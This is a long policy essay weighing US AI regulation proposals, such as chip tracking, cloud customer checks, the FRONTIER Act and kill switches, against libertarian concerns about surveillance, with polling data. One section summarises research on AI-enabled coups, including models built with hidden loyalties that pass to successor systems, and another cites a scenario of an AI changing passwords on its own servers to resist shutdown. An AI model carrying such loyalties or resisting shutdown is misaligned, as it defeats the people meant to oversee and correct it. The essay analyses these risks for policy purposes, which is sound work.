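Bostrom's argument for watching everyone applies when destruction is cheap and easy, but frontier AI is still very expensive to build. The recent state laws begin to apply to training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of this size would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips running continuously. Very few organisations can do this, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

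The surveillance a safety proposal needs depends on which activity it would control. The table ranks the main options by how many ordinary people each would place under surveillance.

| Measure | Whom it watches | Ordinary people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting large developers and data centres | Companies that train the strongest models | Almost none |
| Locating advanced chips | Companies that own AI chips | Few, unless the rules cover gaming hardware |
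| Checking cloud customers | Anyone who rents enough computing power | Few with a high threshold, millions with none |
| Checking or monitoring chatbot users | Everyone who uses the service | Hundreds of millions |
| Policing the use of openly released models | Anyone with a suitable computer | Potentially everyone |

**Large developers and data centres.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require documents and incident reports from a few companies, and the June 2026 executive order set up government tests of models. None of these measures gives an official a reason to read a private citizen's messages. Stricter proposals would subject more people to monitoring because they set lower thresholds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, suggest that nobody should own more than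 eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. That limit would cover many universities and small firms but hardly any households.

American export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China, but large-scale smuggling undermines them, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require location checks for advanced chips and make chipmakers report possible diversions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

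One way to check a chip's location is for a server in a known place to send it a signal and time the reply. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers only about 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in that time, so the chip can't be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. This check can show roughly which country a chip is in, but not who is using it or for what, so it reveals far less than police learn about a driver from one of Flock's plate readers.

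Both security conservatives and AI safety groups support the idea. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) backs the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, says that location checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". It adds that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding location would require minimal technical change. Libertarians may find that less reassuring than the lobbyists intend, because a later Congress could just as easily require chips to report what they are computing.

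In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A July report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026) predicted that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and in November it was still a candidate for inclusion. Nvidia has begun to act without the bill, and on 1 December IANS (2026) reported that the company would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

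Congress also has an option that needs no tracking. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward and protect people who report smuggling, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It relies on employees who already know about a crime.

A developer barred from buying chips can still rent them over the internet unless cloud companies know who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A bill that the House passed in January 2026 would extend export controls to remote use, which would also give the companies a strong reason to check. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule aimed at foreigners would also lead companies to collect Americans' identities.

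Requiring cloud companies to check their customers would resemble what banks have done for decades. That should worry libertarians, because under the third-party doctrine the police may be able to obtain, without a warrant, records that the law makes a company collect. A high threshold would avoid most of the problem. A rule that covered only customers who rented more than $10 million of computing power would exempt nearly every student, hobbyist and small business.

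Lutnick's letter of June 2026 shows how an export rule can reach the general public. To keep Fable 5 online for Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality. Rules against misuse could have a similar effect. If the law required developers to detect people seeking help with weapons, their software would have to scan everybody's conversations, and the companies would have to decide which ones to report. Many developers already look for dangerous use voluntarily, but a legal duty to report it would turn their security work into a source of information for the police.

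**Openly released models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. No company can then cut off a dangerous user or record what the model is doing. To control how people use such a model, a state would have to inspect private computers or monitor what people type into them, which is close to Bostrom's panopticon. State laws such as SB 53 don't attempt this, because they impose duties on developers.

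A government could instead ban developers from releasing the most dangerous models openly. That would require watching a few companies, but it would take away a protection that some libertarians value highly, since people who run their own models don't depend on a company that officials can pressure. The ban would work only as long as every country with capable developers enforced it, which raises the problem of global governance again.

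The ranking could also change as AI gets cheaper. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by a factor of 1,000, the $140 million run would cost $140,000, which thousands of firms and some wealthy individuals could afford. A rule with a fixed threshold would then miss them, and lowering the threshold to keep up would mean monitoring more people every year. Libertarians who want to avoid that have a reason to care what developers release now, while there are still few relevant companies.

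Even then, a government might not have to watch what people do on their computers. Someone who gets a recipe for a virus from an AI model still has to make the virus. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. The companies would check biologists' orders, and the rest of the public would never notice. Cyberattacks are harder to stop this way, because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. The alternative to watching users in that case is to fix the software that attackers would target.

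## Which frontier-model rules fit with distrust of state power

Rules for a few large developers don't require the state to watch the public, but they can give officials power over the developers. Libertarians who distrust that power also have a reason to want some of the rules, because anyone trying to seize control of a country, from inside the government or a company, would benefit from AI abilities that nobody else knew about.

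### How a small group could use AI to seize power

A coup needs soldiers and officials, and they can refuse, as the confrontation in Seoul showed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, argue that advanced AI could do these people's work and leave nobody to refuse. Tom Davidson, who discusses the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, also studies how quickly AI might advance. The report describes three routes:

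1. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person.
2. The chief executive of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models. A model would serve its customers normally until its hidden master needed it. If AI systems designed their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on, including to systems that an army later bought.
3. A few people in a company or a government could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they could take over.

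Forethought's newsletter version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the third route makes the other two easier. A head of state could ask an AI that only they could use which systems would help with a coup, and a chief executive could use one to plant loyalties that nobody else could detect. The danger is greatest if one project pulls far ahead or if armies deploy fully autonomous AI.

Limits on state use can address the first route, the one Barak and Tokson fear. The other two, exclusive access and secret loyalties, can begin inside a private company, where warrants and bans on buying data have no effect. The restricted release of Mythos 5 is already a mild form of exclusive access. Secret loyalties are still a forecast. Davidson and colleagues explain how someone could create one but cite no case in which someone has. Banerjee builds on their report in *Secretly Loyal AIs* and thinks people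 underrate the danger.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. In a forum post presenting *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson also calls for transparency about what AI systems can do, monitoring of their activity, and security against insiders who tamper with training. The recommendations for governments are to adopt principles for their own use of AI, buy critical systems from several suppliers, and increase their oversight of frontier projects.

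Libertarians could accept most of this list. Buying from several suppliers restricts only the government. Legally required audits and transparency are frontier-model safety rules, but they expose secrets without telling anyone what to build. The recommendation for more government oversight is harder to accept because the overseers may work for the person planning the coup, so it matters who receives the information. If a developer reports a model's new ability only to the commerce secretary, the president can learn of it while the president's opponents can't. If the developer publishes the report, rival companies, journalists and legislators learn of it too. Publishing every detail might help criminals, so a law could require developers to announce that an ability exists and send the details to members of both parties in Congress.

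Davidson also suggests that advocates of slowing AI development might persuade more people by talking about coups than about AI escaping control. Libertarians should be wary of using coup risk to argue for a slowdown, because a government would need power over every developer to enforce it. If the government exempted its own projects, it would gain the exclusive access that the report warns about.

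### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another proposal would restore the check that people provide when they refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should obey the people they work for only within the law. Developers would train agents to refuse orders that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, much as soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders. Earlier writers on the subject mostly imagined translating statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can already read laws and reason about them.

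Barak's example of a politicised tax agency shows how this might work. Federal law already forbids the president to ask the agency to audit a particular person, so a law-following agent would refuse such an order if it could trace it to the president. Barak fears that each agent would see only one file at a time, in which case it couldn't trace the order.

The proposal also can't stop abuse that is legal. An agent would analyse location data that its agency had lawfully bought, and if a ruler persuaded the legislature to change the law, the agent would follow the new one. Developers who adopt the idea on their own also take a risk, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon can treat built-in refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. Congress could remove that risk by requiring agencies to buy only agents that refuse illegal orders.

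Libertarians object to many existing laws, so they would not want every private assistant to enforce them. The proposal mostly avoids this problem by focusing on government and on core laws. It works best as a condition on what agencies may buy, so it mainly limits state use.

### Three questions for each rule

The rules that developers might face range from publishing a safety plan to obeying a ban. Someone who distrusts officials can ask whether each rule lets officials decide who may release a model, whether it gives the state data on ordinary users, and whether a court can check what officials do against published criteria. The table gives the answers for typical versions of these rules and for mandatory kill switches.

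| Rule | Officials decide on release? | State gets data on ordinary users? | Court review against published criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Rarely, when a report describes what a user did | Yes |
| Outside audit | No, unless a bad audit blocks release | Possibly, through records the auditor collects | Partly, because "adequate" safety is a matter of judgment |
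| Government testing | Not formally, but officials can press a company to wait | No | Hardly, while the tests are voluntary and classified |
| Pre-release approval | Yes | No | Only if a law sets the criteria, and delay hurts the company meanwhile |
| Ban or pause | No, if it applies to everyone | No, unless it covers models people already run themselves | Yes, if the law sets a clear threshold |
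| Mandatory kill switch | Yes, after release, if officials can order a shutdown | No | Partly, and usually after the shutdown |

Disclosure and incident reporting do well on all three questions, and approval does badly on the first. Voluntary testing does worse than its name suggests, because a court has no decision to review when a company gives in to informal government pressure.

A ban does better than a licence on the three questions, even though it restricts developers far more, because Congress would write it once for everyone and no official could trade an exemption for a favour. The questions measure only how much power a rule gives officials. A libertarian would have to separately weigh the freedom a ban takes from developers against the harm it prevents.

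### The draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law that relies mainly on the first three rungs. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it ran to 269 pages and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, lists these main terms for frontier AI:

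- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how they judge catastrophic risk, protect their model weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally.
- Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and their risk assessments.
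- Large developers must hire a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, to check that they follow the framework and that the framework is good enough.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets a basis in law and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It evaluates models, writes voluntary standards and licenses the auditors.
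- States may not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They keep their general laws and can still regulate how people use AI. This override ends after three years.

The testing centre would have no power to approve models. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes the draft as requiring disclosure instead of government approval. A developer that breaks the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. If a developer disclosed a risk and released the model anyway, the risk would at least be public.

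The Cato Institute reviewed the draft in June and wrote that it "seems to strike a balance" between addressing safety concerns and avoiding overly prescriptive vetting before release. Its reasoning started from distrust of officials. Commerce had just forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without published criteria, and Cato argued that light regulation can help innovation when it replaces an unpredictable system that depends on officials' discretion. Cato also liked that companies could take risks as long as they planned for them, and that regulators could later compare a company's conduct with its published plans.

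Cato had three main complaints:

- Licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture, as other government licences have. Even so, Cato thought private auditors might protect a politically unpopular company if officials made unfounded safety claims against it.
- Most of the system would expire after three years, unless Congress renewed it, which would leave companies at the mercy of political change.
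- The draft would make large developers give maintainers of important open-source software access to their models. If that meant free access, Cato would consider it significant government overreach.

Cato's second complaint is the least persuasive on libertarian grounds. Companies want stable rules, but an expiry date forces supporters of a government power to win another vote. It makes sense to let an official's powers expire but keep the duty to publish. The draft would have ended nearly all its provisions at once, including the override of state laws, so companies might have faced fifty sets of state rules again when the federal ones expired.

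Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, also for Cato, welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress rather than the White House would set policy. One of her four principles for AI policy is that lawmakers should consider safeguards for the government's own use of data and AI. The draft did little about that. It ordered a study of how officials pressure AI companies to limit what people can say, but assigned it to the Commerce Department, which had just pressured an AI company itself. It contained no warrant rule and no limit on government purchases of data.

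### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier part of the June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte's office (2026) says the bill would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the June draft in ways that matter for the three questions.

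| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Every large developer | Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
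| Power to suspend a model | None | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| State laws overridden | All that specifically regulate model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Expiry | Most provisions after three years | None |

By early September, the House had only referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Other AI bills moved faster. House Science Committee Republicans report that their committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

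By early December 2026, neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act was law. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January die, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Members of both parties objected to the override of state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, DLA Piper notes. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, the Future of Privacy Forum reports.

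Libertarians can reasonably support or oppose the override. It would spare developers from dealing with dozens of regulators, but it would also leave them with a single regulator whose mistakes no state could avoid. One clear advantage of the FRONTIER Act's version for libertarians is that it expressly lets states keep laws on how state governments buy and use AI, so Montana could continue restricting its own agencies.

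### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's most important addition would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing crimes such as cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control.

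The process has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgment. The developer must normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show "adequate evidence" and share it with the developer, but also chooses the hearing officer.
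3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a written finding. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can then challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

This is much better than the letter that removed Fable 5. The secretary would have to give reasons, say what the company must do to get the order lifted, and send Congress a copy within three days. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) that this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if the president or anyone else tried another route. This clause would close much of the gap left by the June executive order.

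The weak point is timing, because no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days in June, so the whole episode could have ended before a judge saw the order. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would ever review it on any other ground. The secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days off the market could badly damage a company about to sell shares. The constitutional exception also might not cover a company's claim that officials were punishing its speech.

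Anthropic might still have lost under the bill's definition. The company's best argument in June was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. The bill excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so officials could argue that a rival's chatbot doesn't count.

Congress could fix the timing by letting a judge review a provisional order within days, while keeping the order in force during the review. The secretary could still act within hours in a real emergency. The power to suspend should also expire after a few years, as most of the June draft would have. Cato wrote its favourable assessment before the suspension power existed, so it is not evidence that Cato supports that power.

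### Kill switches

Representatives Ted Lieu, a progressive Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

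Requiring developers to have a shutdown switch raises different concerns from giving the government power to use it, and the requirement itself should trouble few libertarians. A company that can't turn off its own product is a danger to others, and most developers that run models on their own servers can already turn them off. Anthropic cut off two models within hours in June. But developers can't shut down models they have openly released, so unless the law exempted those models, a switch requirement could amount to a ban on openly releasing any model it covers.

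The second part is much closer to licensing. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. For libertarians, Homeland Security is an especially bad choice for this power because it runs the Mobile Fortify face-scanning app and has bought Americans' location data.

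The trigger for government action also matters. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, officials could act after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But Lieu writes of shutting down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". Libertarians should insist on the incident test, because a court can check a death count, while officials could say that almost any advanced model poses a risk. Lieu also promises a graduated response, with restrictions first and a shutdown only when nothing less will do.

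The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, and says that good science fiction makes for bad policy. OpenAI's testing incident that summer makes it harder to dismiss the scenario entirely. The password example still raises a fair point, because a switch that depends on the system it is supposed to stop may not work. A useful law would require companies to test their switches and keep them out of reach of both the AI and outside hackers.

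### Whether disclosure grows into licensing

David Sacks called reporting requirements a stepping stone to approval, and the history of the FRONTIER Act gives him some support. In about seven weeks, the bill's sponsors shortened the deadline for incident reports, dropped the expiry date and added the suspension power. They also added a rule that large developers must register, by filing a statement about their ownership and paying a fee, before they can develop or operate a frontier model. The commerce official in charge of AI security would also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to decide how to plan for risks.

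Parts of the bill should slow this growth. The official can't refuse a properly filed registration, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that spends billions. The official can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but can't lower them, so extending the rules to smaller companies would take a new law. The government must go to court to collect a fine. The bill sets no penalty for a poor audit result alone, although a developer can be fined for ignoring its own published framework.

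These features are probably enough to stop officials from turning disclosure into licensing on their own. They can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, but Congress could do that without a disclosure law too. Commerce also required a licence for Fable 5 when no federal disclosure law existed. The weakest point is the minimum requirements for frameworks, because an official could make them so demanding that only approved plans would pass. Congress could limit the requirements to which topics a framework must cover and leave the content to developers.

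### Whether auditors stay independent

An auditor could come to serve the company that pays it or the official who licenses it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers paid them. An AI auditor that wants repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses both pressures. Auditors must disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. Congress's investigators would report every year on whether the auditors were really independent.

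Other provisions make the problem worse. A licensed auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and an auditor that followed the official's rules and guidance could not be guilty of such misconduct. Libertarians usually rely on liability to keep private auditors honest, but here the auditor would have much more to fear from the official who issues licences than from victims. An auditor must also report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so one eager to please could help bring about an emergency order.

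The safeguards are therefore insufficient, but the same bill has a better rule for large developers below the top tier. They would hire any competent outside auditor, who wouldn't need a government licence, and they couldn't make the payment depend on the result. Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. Congress could extend the bill's rule to the biggest developers and make auditors liable for negligent work. Fewer firms might then be willing to audit, because few insurers would cover a catastrophe, so a cap on damages might be necessary.

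Audits could also give the government access to ordinary users' conversations. Auditors would have access to a developer's records and systems, and the attorney general could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. If an auditor had copied users' conversations to check how well a safety filter worked, the Justice Department could read them without a warrant. The bill lets companies remove personal information from the public version of a report but doesn't keep it from the government. A short clause requiring officials to get a warrant for user conversations would solve this problem.

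### Whether large firms gain

Compliance costs tend to favour big companies, which can spread the same cost over more business. The thresholds exist largely to prevent this. A start-up that trains a frontier model but spends less than $1 billion over three years would only have to publish reports on its releases and report serious incidents.

The rules would still burden the smaller of the companies they cover more heavily. Suppose they cost every large developer $5 million a year, an invented figure. A company that spends $1 billion over three years, or about $330 million a year, would lose 1.5 percent of its budget, while one that spends ten times as much would lose 0.15 percent. This disadvantage is real but small compared with the price of chips. Licensing would be much worse for smaller firms, since a delay of several months could ruin a company with one product. The design therefore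 deals adequately with this objection.

The revenue thresholds create a different problem for people who worry about coups. A company that kept its best model to itself might earn very little. However much it spent, it would escape the main duties if its revenue stayed below $500 million under the June draft, or below $50 million under the FRONTIER Act. A rich, secretive project with no customers is the kind that Davidson and colleagues should worry about most. A threshold based on spending alone would cover it without affecting small businesses.

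### Exemptions for national security

The exemptions are the most serious flaw from a libertarian point of view, because they cover the government's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act has three:

- The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".
- When a developer supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, it can postpone the public report until it releases the model more widely. It has to send the report to the Commerce Department.
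- Developers can remove information from their published reports to protect national security.

A company could therefore build a special model for an intelligence agency and never tell the public that it exists. Commerce would know, but it answers to the same president as the agency. The word "lawful" offers some protection, since a coup would be unlawful, but it doesn't limit legal surveillance. Officials would also usually be the first to decide what the law allows.

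The bill's list of harms also leaves out seizures of power. It covers models that escape the control of their developer or user, but a model that helped its developer's chief executive take over would still be under control. A hidden loyalty might count if the model turned against its users and many people died, but by then the harm would already have happened. The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, though planting a secret loyalty might not violate any such law. The FRONTIER Act dropped that protection.

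Confidential reports to the commerce official therefore don't fully answer this objection. Congress could require developers to send the reports to the intelligence committees of both houses as well, where members of the opposition party would see them. It could also make developers check for hidden loyalties before selling a model to the government, and protect any employee who reported one. These changes wouldn't let an official block a release or read a private person's messages, but they also wouldn't restrict what an agency does with a model once it has one. That would take the warrant rules and purchase bans in the Government Surveillance Reform Act, or a requirement that Congress approve major government uses of AI.

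## What opinion research and political records show about the argument's effect

A person who distrusts officials can consistently support both warrant rules for the government and published safety plans for AI companies. But listeners don't always reason that carefully, and there are two rival predictions about what happens when they hear that governments are the main AI danger.

One prediction is that people who learn that police use AI to track cars and protesters will come to see AI as dangerous in general, and so will also want rules for the companies that build it. A post on the forum LessWrong states this view in its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The other prediction is that people will conclude that officials abuse whatever power they get, and will oppose every AI regulator, even one that only collects safety plans. David Sacks's version of the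 message encourages this reaction because he went straight from surveillance to the dangers of regulation.

### Polls on surveillance, trust and safety rules

Morning Consult polled 2,200 US adults in March for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Sixty-two percent said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track and analyse citizens' communications and movements, while 24 percent said it should. Sixty-one percent had little or no trust in the federal government to use such tools without abusing them.

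About three-quarters of respondents were worried about AI surveillance, but only 57 percent supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, and 26 percent opposed them. About three-quarters wanted human judgment in decisions to kill. The headline of the group's announcement, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), therefore overstates support for limits on surveillance.

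Attitudes toward surveillance also depend on which agency conducts it. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,003 citizens in June how often technology companies should hand over customers' data when an agency requests it. For the FBI, 35 percent said always or usually and 31 percent said rarely or never. For ICE, the figures were 27 and 44 percent. Much of the distrust is therefore of particular agencies, whereas libertarians distrust the power to conduct surveillance, whichever agency holds it.

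The public doesn't clearly share the libertarian ranking of dangers either. The main finding of Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) is that voters consider Big Tech a greater threat than government.

Three polls from 2026 suggest that distrust of officials does not make people oppose AI rules, since the groups that trust the government least are not the ones that want the fewest rules. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) measured confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked 1,330 citizens whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between competing policies.

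| Percent who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, 2024 (Pew) | 54 | 70 |
| had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, February 2026 (Pew) | 74 | 61 |
| said the government had done too little to regulate AI, February–March 2026 (Annenberg) | 77 | 53 |
| preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | 82 | 77 |
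| preferred government-led to company-led standards, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | 67 | 61 |

Democrats became much more distrustful after Trump took office, but they were still the party that most wanted regulation. If, as the two February polls found, 74 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government and 77 percent thought it had done too little, at least 51 percent must have held both views. Among Republicans, the minimum is 14 percent.

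That is some evidence against the idea that distrust spreads, but the polls mix different kinds of distrust. A Democrat may doubt that the Trump administration will regulate AI companies at all, while a libertarian fears that it will regulate them too much and use the power against its critics. Both would tell a pollster that they lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The same ambiguity affects CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), in which two-thirds of 2,064 adults expressed the doubt described in the title.

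The AI Policy Institute favours safety rules, and the wording of its questions probably raised support for them. Its standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons, which few people want to leave unregulated. But the institute attached the strongest objection to most options, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support government tests of models for national security risks (65 percent to 56 percent), perhaps because Republicans ran the agencies that would do the testing.

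The institute's poll ended on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so respondents had not yet seen an American official take a frontier model off the market. Asking the same questions again a month later would have been a rough test of whether an abuse of power turns people against safety rules.

AI also divides the parties less than most issues do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become strongly polarising. If voters have not yet settled into partisan positions, a persuasive message could still change many minds in either direction.

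### How pollsters identify libertarians

None of these polls reports results for libertarians. Morning Consult sorted its respondents into liberals, moderates and conservatives, and a libertarian could plausibly pick any of the three. Party affiliation is also a poor proxy. In Pew Research Center's *In search of libertarians*, an analysis of 2014 surveys, only 12 percent of Republicans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. Even if all of them had opposed mandatory safety standards in the 2026 poll, Republican support could still have reached 77 percent, with about 88 percent of other Republicans in favour.

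Pollsters identify libertarians in three main ways:

- **By label.** They ask people whether the word describes them. In Pew's survey, 14 percent said yes, but the share fell to 11 percent after Pew removed people who couldn't pick the right definition from a list.
- **By opinions.** They ask about the proper role of government and classify people by their answers. The Reason-Rupe poll, run for Reason, counts someone as libertarian if they want government to have a limited role in both economic and social affairs. According to The Christian Century, a 2013 survey by the research group PRRI found that 13 percent of Americans accepted the label but only 7 percent qualified by their opinions.
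- **By statistical grouping.** Software sorts people into clusters that answer many questions alike. Pew's final set of seven groups contained no libertarian one. An earlier version with 12 groups did, and it held about 5 percent of the public, but it disappeared when the researchers changed the model.

Loosely worded questions produce much higher estimates of how many people are libertarian. The Cato Institute reports that 44 percent of respondents accepted a self-description that included the word "libertarian". In Reason's *Do Libertarian Voters Actually Exist?* (2017), Cato's polling director put the share of voters at up to one in five, while the political scientist Lee Drutman found almost none. The dispute matters because Cato gains influence if there are many libertarian voters, and a study's conclusions about libertarians depend on whom it counts.

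Under the narrower definitions, a normal poll includes too few libertarians to measure their views reliably. Eleven percent of Morning Consult's 2,200 respondents would be about 240 people, which gives a margin of error of more than 6 points. Seven percent of the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents would be about 70 people, which gives a margin of nearly 12 points. If 50 percent of that group agreed with a statement, the true figure could be anywhere from 38 to 62 percent, and weighting the sample to match the population would widen that range further.

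Self-described libertarians are also less distinctive than their label suggests. In 2014, 41 percent of those who knew the definition said government regulation of business was necessary to protect the public. Forty-two percent would let police stop and search anyone who fit a suspect's general description, compared with 41 percent of the whole public. They cared somewhat more about privacy, with 82 percent of them and 74 percent of the public saying Americans shouldn't have to give up privacy and freedom to be safe from terrorism. These figures are old, but they suggest that a self-described libertarian may not react to a message about surveillance the way a Cato scholar would.

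### Distrust of government and support for AI rules

Two academic surveys directly examined whether people who distrust government oppose AI regulation, and their findings conflict. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. They found strong support for regulation in all seven countries. Support did not vary significantly with left-right ideology or trust in government, but it was higher among people who thought AI was risky.

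In a conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of hypothetical policies with randomly varied features. Policies that put safety ahead of innovation were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that did the reverse. Government authority had only about a 3-point advantage over self-regulation by companies, though Americans clearly preferred government authority. Respondents favoured government authority over AI used in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI used in the workplace. Libertarians would find this strange, because police forces and armies are part of the state, so government oversight of them means the state oversees itself.

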